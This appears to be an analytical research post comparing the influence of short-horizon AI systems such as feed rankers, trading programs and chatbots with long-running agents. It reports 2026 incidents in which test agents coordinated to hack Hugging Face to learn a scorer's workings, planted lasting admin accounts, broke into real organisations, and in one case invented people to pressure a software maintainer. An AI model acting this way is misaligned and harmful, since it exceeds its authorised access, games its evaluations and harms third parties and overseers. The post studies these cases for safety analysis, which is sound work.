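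An open-ended objective also requires an agent to judge what to do next. In its November report, METR tested this kind of judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few such tasks to establish a trend, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

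For now, these weaknesses favour people who keep the long-range objective themselves and give agents pieces of work that a person can check. That person can catch a mistaken assumption about a delivery, for example, before the next hundred decisions depend on it. The advantage comes from correcting mistakes, so an agent that became good at finding its own would need less human checking.

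## What influence each kind of system has had in the world

The AI systems that have influenced the most people finish each job in a fraction of a second, while the agents that caused the most alarm in 2026 worked on a single test for hours or days. The difference is mainly in how long the systems run, rather than in how far ahead their objectives extend. The agents' assignments ended with the test, and no published incident clearly involves an AI system whose objective extends over years. In this section, "short-horizon" describes systems whose objective ends with a click, a trade, a trip or a conversation, and "long-running" describes agents that spend hours or days on one task.

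We can compare the influence of long-horizon and short-horizon systems by how far it reached, how much of it remained after people stepped in, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether it served one of the system's goals.

### Feed ranking and political attitudes

By the end of 2023, more than three billion people used Facebook each month, according to its owner, Meta, and a ranking program ordered much of what they saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues tested how much the order of posts matters. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers used the social network X with a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them down for some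 people and up for others.

On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. This change is small for one person, but a platform can reorder everyone's feed at once. The experiment measured the influence of ranking, but it didn't test the effect of a longer horizon because it changed which posts the ranking favoured and left its time horizon the same.

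Other experiments found less influence. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

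*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, people who switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. If this also happens elsewhere, experiments that turn off a ranking program for a few months will understate the influence it has already had.

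None of these studies shows that a ranking program had a political goal. A program that predicts engagement can produce such effects as a by-product, and the platform authorised the ranking even if nobody there intended them.

### Trades, routes and conversations

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders. The program did no planning, and the trades served nobody's goal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that the program had traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff stopped the program the same morning, but exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, and the investors who rescued Knight took about 70% of the company.

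Navigation apps have wide effects even when they work correctly. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a side road, which takes 3 minutes for every 100 cars on it. An app that gives each driver the fastest route will keep sending cars down the side road until all 1,000 are on it and everyone takes 30 minutes. If only half took the side road, the average trip would last 22.5 minutes. The app gives each driver the correct route, but the average trip is a third longer than it would be with an even split, and the side road carries twice as many cars. In January 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were directing commuters through them and the town had no control over the apps.

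A chatbot's effect can last much longer than its objective. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Three exchanges reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These experiments measured what chatbots can do when researchers give them a target and a willing listener, not how much chatbots have already changed public opinion.

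### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents produced more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

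According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

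The agents divided up the work. One that was running low on budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. When agents found a way into Hugging Face, over 90% of those already active on the message board quickly joined the attack.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One refused to take part, but another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

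The attack ended with little resistance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had classified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of the remaining agents noted that their access no longer worked and decided to wait.

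### A bounded aim with a wide effect

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
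| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive in about 60% of cases and finding solutions or records as the main motive in about 30%. The two motives overlap, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI instead emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but on both accounts they were trying to pass a test.

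Many of the agents couldn't pass honestly. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents could already produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

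This is strong evidence that a short objective horizon doesn't limit how much harm a system does before its task ends. An agent has no more reason to act once its objective ends, but that end point doesn't determine which actions it takes before then. An impossible task makes this worse, because the agent never finishes. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to reason.

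Soares argued that a system good at long tasks has to get around obstacles, and these agents did so with unusual persistence. His second claim, that such systems will pursue targets nobody assigned, has less support because most of the activity still served the assigned test. The more ordinary explanation in OpenAI's review is that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using parts of their environment that were supposed to be off limits. This behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

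Some agents did act to bring about results after their own runs had ended. They arranged for other agents to receive information about the scoring after they themselves had submitted their answers, although this could not help them and might have caused them to fail. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done neither. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to work with other agents may explain this behavior. These agents' aims extended past their own runs, but only by hours or days, and only to other agents taking the same test.

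### Tests that reached other organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In another, Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after recognising that the company was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case in September.

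The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes more serious behaviour in a smaller set of tests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. The volunteer refused the code. AISI believes the agent did this to complete the exercise, but can't yet say how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

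In a later review, Anthropic restarted the exercise many times from one point in the transcript, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every model had the same task and history, so neither task length nor the stated objective can explain the difference. The models could have learned objectives with different horizons, but a simpler explanation is that they differ in how readily they accept harm to others. AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued when told that its targets were real people with no connection to the test.

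### The four questions side by side

| System | Reach | What remained after people stepped in | Authorised? | Goal it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranking | Up to billions of people | Some changed opinions and new accounts to follow | Yes, by the platform | Engagement |
| Knight's trading program | 397 million shares | A loss of over $460 million | The program, but not those trades | None |
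| Navigation apps | Traffic through whole towns | The apps, and closed streets | Yes, by drivers | Each driver's quickest trip |
| Persuasive chatbots | One person per conversation | Changed beliefs, for at least two months | Yes, by researchers | The assigned persuasion |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Mainly one company, plus OpenAI's own systems | Stolen data, and material that later agents reused | No | Passing a test |
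| Claude models in Anthropic's tests | Three organisations in the first report | Stolen data and credentials | No | Completing an exercise |
| Agents in AISI's tests | A few people and projects | Accounts that later agents reused | No | Completing an exercise |

The short-horizon systems have reached far more people than the long-running agents have, and usually with permission. The agents reached few people but deliberately went where nobody had authorised them to go. No system had both wide reach and a goal of its own that it defended against people.

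The agents' influence is more worrying than its size suggests because they found new routes when people or software blocked them. A feed ranker affects more lives, but it won't try another way to reach someone who deletes the app. Short-horizon systems are well ahead if we measure influence by its effect on people so far, but the long-running agents lead if we measure it by the ability to gain access against people's wishes.

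### Access that outlasts the agent

Power gained for a short-term goal can outlast the goal. In the machine example, an agent with no future after its task had no reason to defend its machines, but also no reason to dismantle them, because that would take effort without helping with the task.

In late June, agents in an OpenAI test gained administrative control of an internal service and created a lasting account on it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and started again with a clean copy. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day new agents were exchanging messages again. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrative access. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

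Each agent pursued its own test, and some used what others had left. No agent had to plan this sequence or survive from one round to the next. AISI saw the same thing on a smaller scale when agents found and reused accounts an earlier agent had set up. A series of agents with short objectives can therefore hold on to something even if none of them would defend it for long.

The people who clean up also have to find nearly all the access left behind. If one run in 1,000 leaves usable access and they find 95% of it, about five ways in will remain after 100,000 runs. Whoever finds those next gains power, and that could as easily be a person as an agent.

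### Gradual disempowerment

Barak and Edelman treat powerful AI with long-term goals as necessary for loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the world without any AI planning to take it.

The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. This gives people influence beyond their formal rights, since they can strike, leave, refuse to fight or withhold their attention. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may fall behind. People then lose that influence because organisations depend on them less.

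Suppose a tenth of the workers in each of two countries go on strike. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work loses 8% of its revenue, while one that gets 20% from them loses only 2%. The workers have the same right to strike in both countries, but the second government can more easily ignore them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws, and governments that rely on those companies for revenue have less reason to resist. People might notice the trend and still be unable to reverse it, because their votes, purchases and public arguments would have much less influence.

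Short-horizon systems could do all of this. A program that screens one job application or writes one advertisement doesn't take the whole process into account. If anything has a long horizon, it is the company that wants to keep growing or the state that wants to stay in power, as in Carlsmith's modular company. But the power people lose doesn't necessarily go to AI systems. Much of it may go to the systems' owners, at least for a while. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that short horizons keep people in control, but it isn't evidence that an AI system's horizon makes no difference to its own power.

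The argument is also weak where it assumes that formal rights lose their force along with economic leverage. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments pay them generous pensions because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers who expect to retire too, and that nobody knows how long a right would survive if almost everyone depended on it. There is little evidence either way so far. Large US companies still spend only a tiny share of their expenses on Claude, so they are far from running without people.

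### Whether undefended influence is easier to reverse

One reply to both arguments is that influence is easier to take back when nobody defends it. Carlsmith makes the same point by comparing a reactor meltdown with an adversary, and the 2026 incidents partly support it. AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. At Hugging Face, a new lock was enough to shut out agents that had taken only hours to spread. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often tried to fool automated checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people.

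Mythos 5 shows that an agent that is hard to redirect can still be easy to stop. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic said in its review that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The agent kept attacking its targets to finish the exercise, but it did not try to break out of AISI's test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

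People also have to notice the influence before they can reverse it. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, after deciding to look. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected anything. Some of this influence therefore lasted for months even though nobody was acting to preserve it.

A system that doesn't protect itself is easy to switch off only while the people who can switch it off want to, and people may have reasons to keep it. A platform that earns money from a ranked feed has reason to keep the feed, and drivers who save five minutes by cutting through Leonia have reason to keep the navigation app that sends them there. If gradual disempowerment happens, reversing it could require companies and governments to give up something that helps them compete, which is much harder than ending a test.

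### How far the record can be trusted

The known incidents are those that somebody looked for and chose to disclose. OpenAI linked an attack to its agents only after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that attack. Developers that haven't searched their records have nothing to report, so a company that has reported several incidents may be more open than one that has reported none.

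Even the best-documented case has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates for the independent investigation, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details. The investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their report objected to the terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack used that model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

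The rates are also hard to compare, because six runs in 141,006 and 10 in 122 come from different tests with different access to the internet. In both, the task was to break into computers, and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its products. The incidents show what the agents could and would do in those tests, but they are a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

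The evidence on short-horizon systems is selective in a different way. Platforms constantly run experiments on their users but publish few of them, and outside researchers can test only what they can reach with a browser extension or a company's permission. Failures like Knight's become public because regulators investigate them, but a ranking program that shifts opinions by a point or two may leave no sign that would prompt an investigation.

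The largest problem with the comparison is that agents and recommenders differ in much more than horizon. The agents could write and run code, and many had the skills of a good hacker. A feed ranker can only order a list, so it couldn't have attacked Hugging Face however long its horizon. A hacking agent confined to one website would have had little effect on what billions of people read.

Some of Anthropic's other disclosures suggest that access matters even when the task is short. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. It used a form on a Philadelphia police site to claim it had information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to the police. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported in October that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications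 to the US State Department. Filling in a form takes a few minutes and doesn't require long-range planning, but these agents could act on public websites and had no clear limits on what they should submit.
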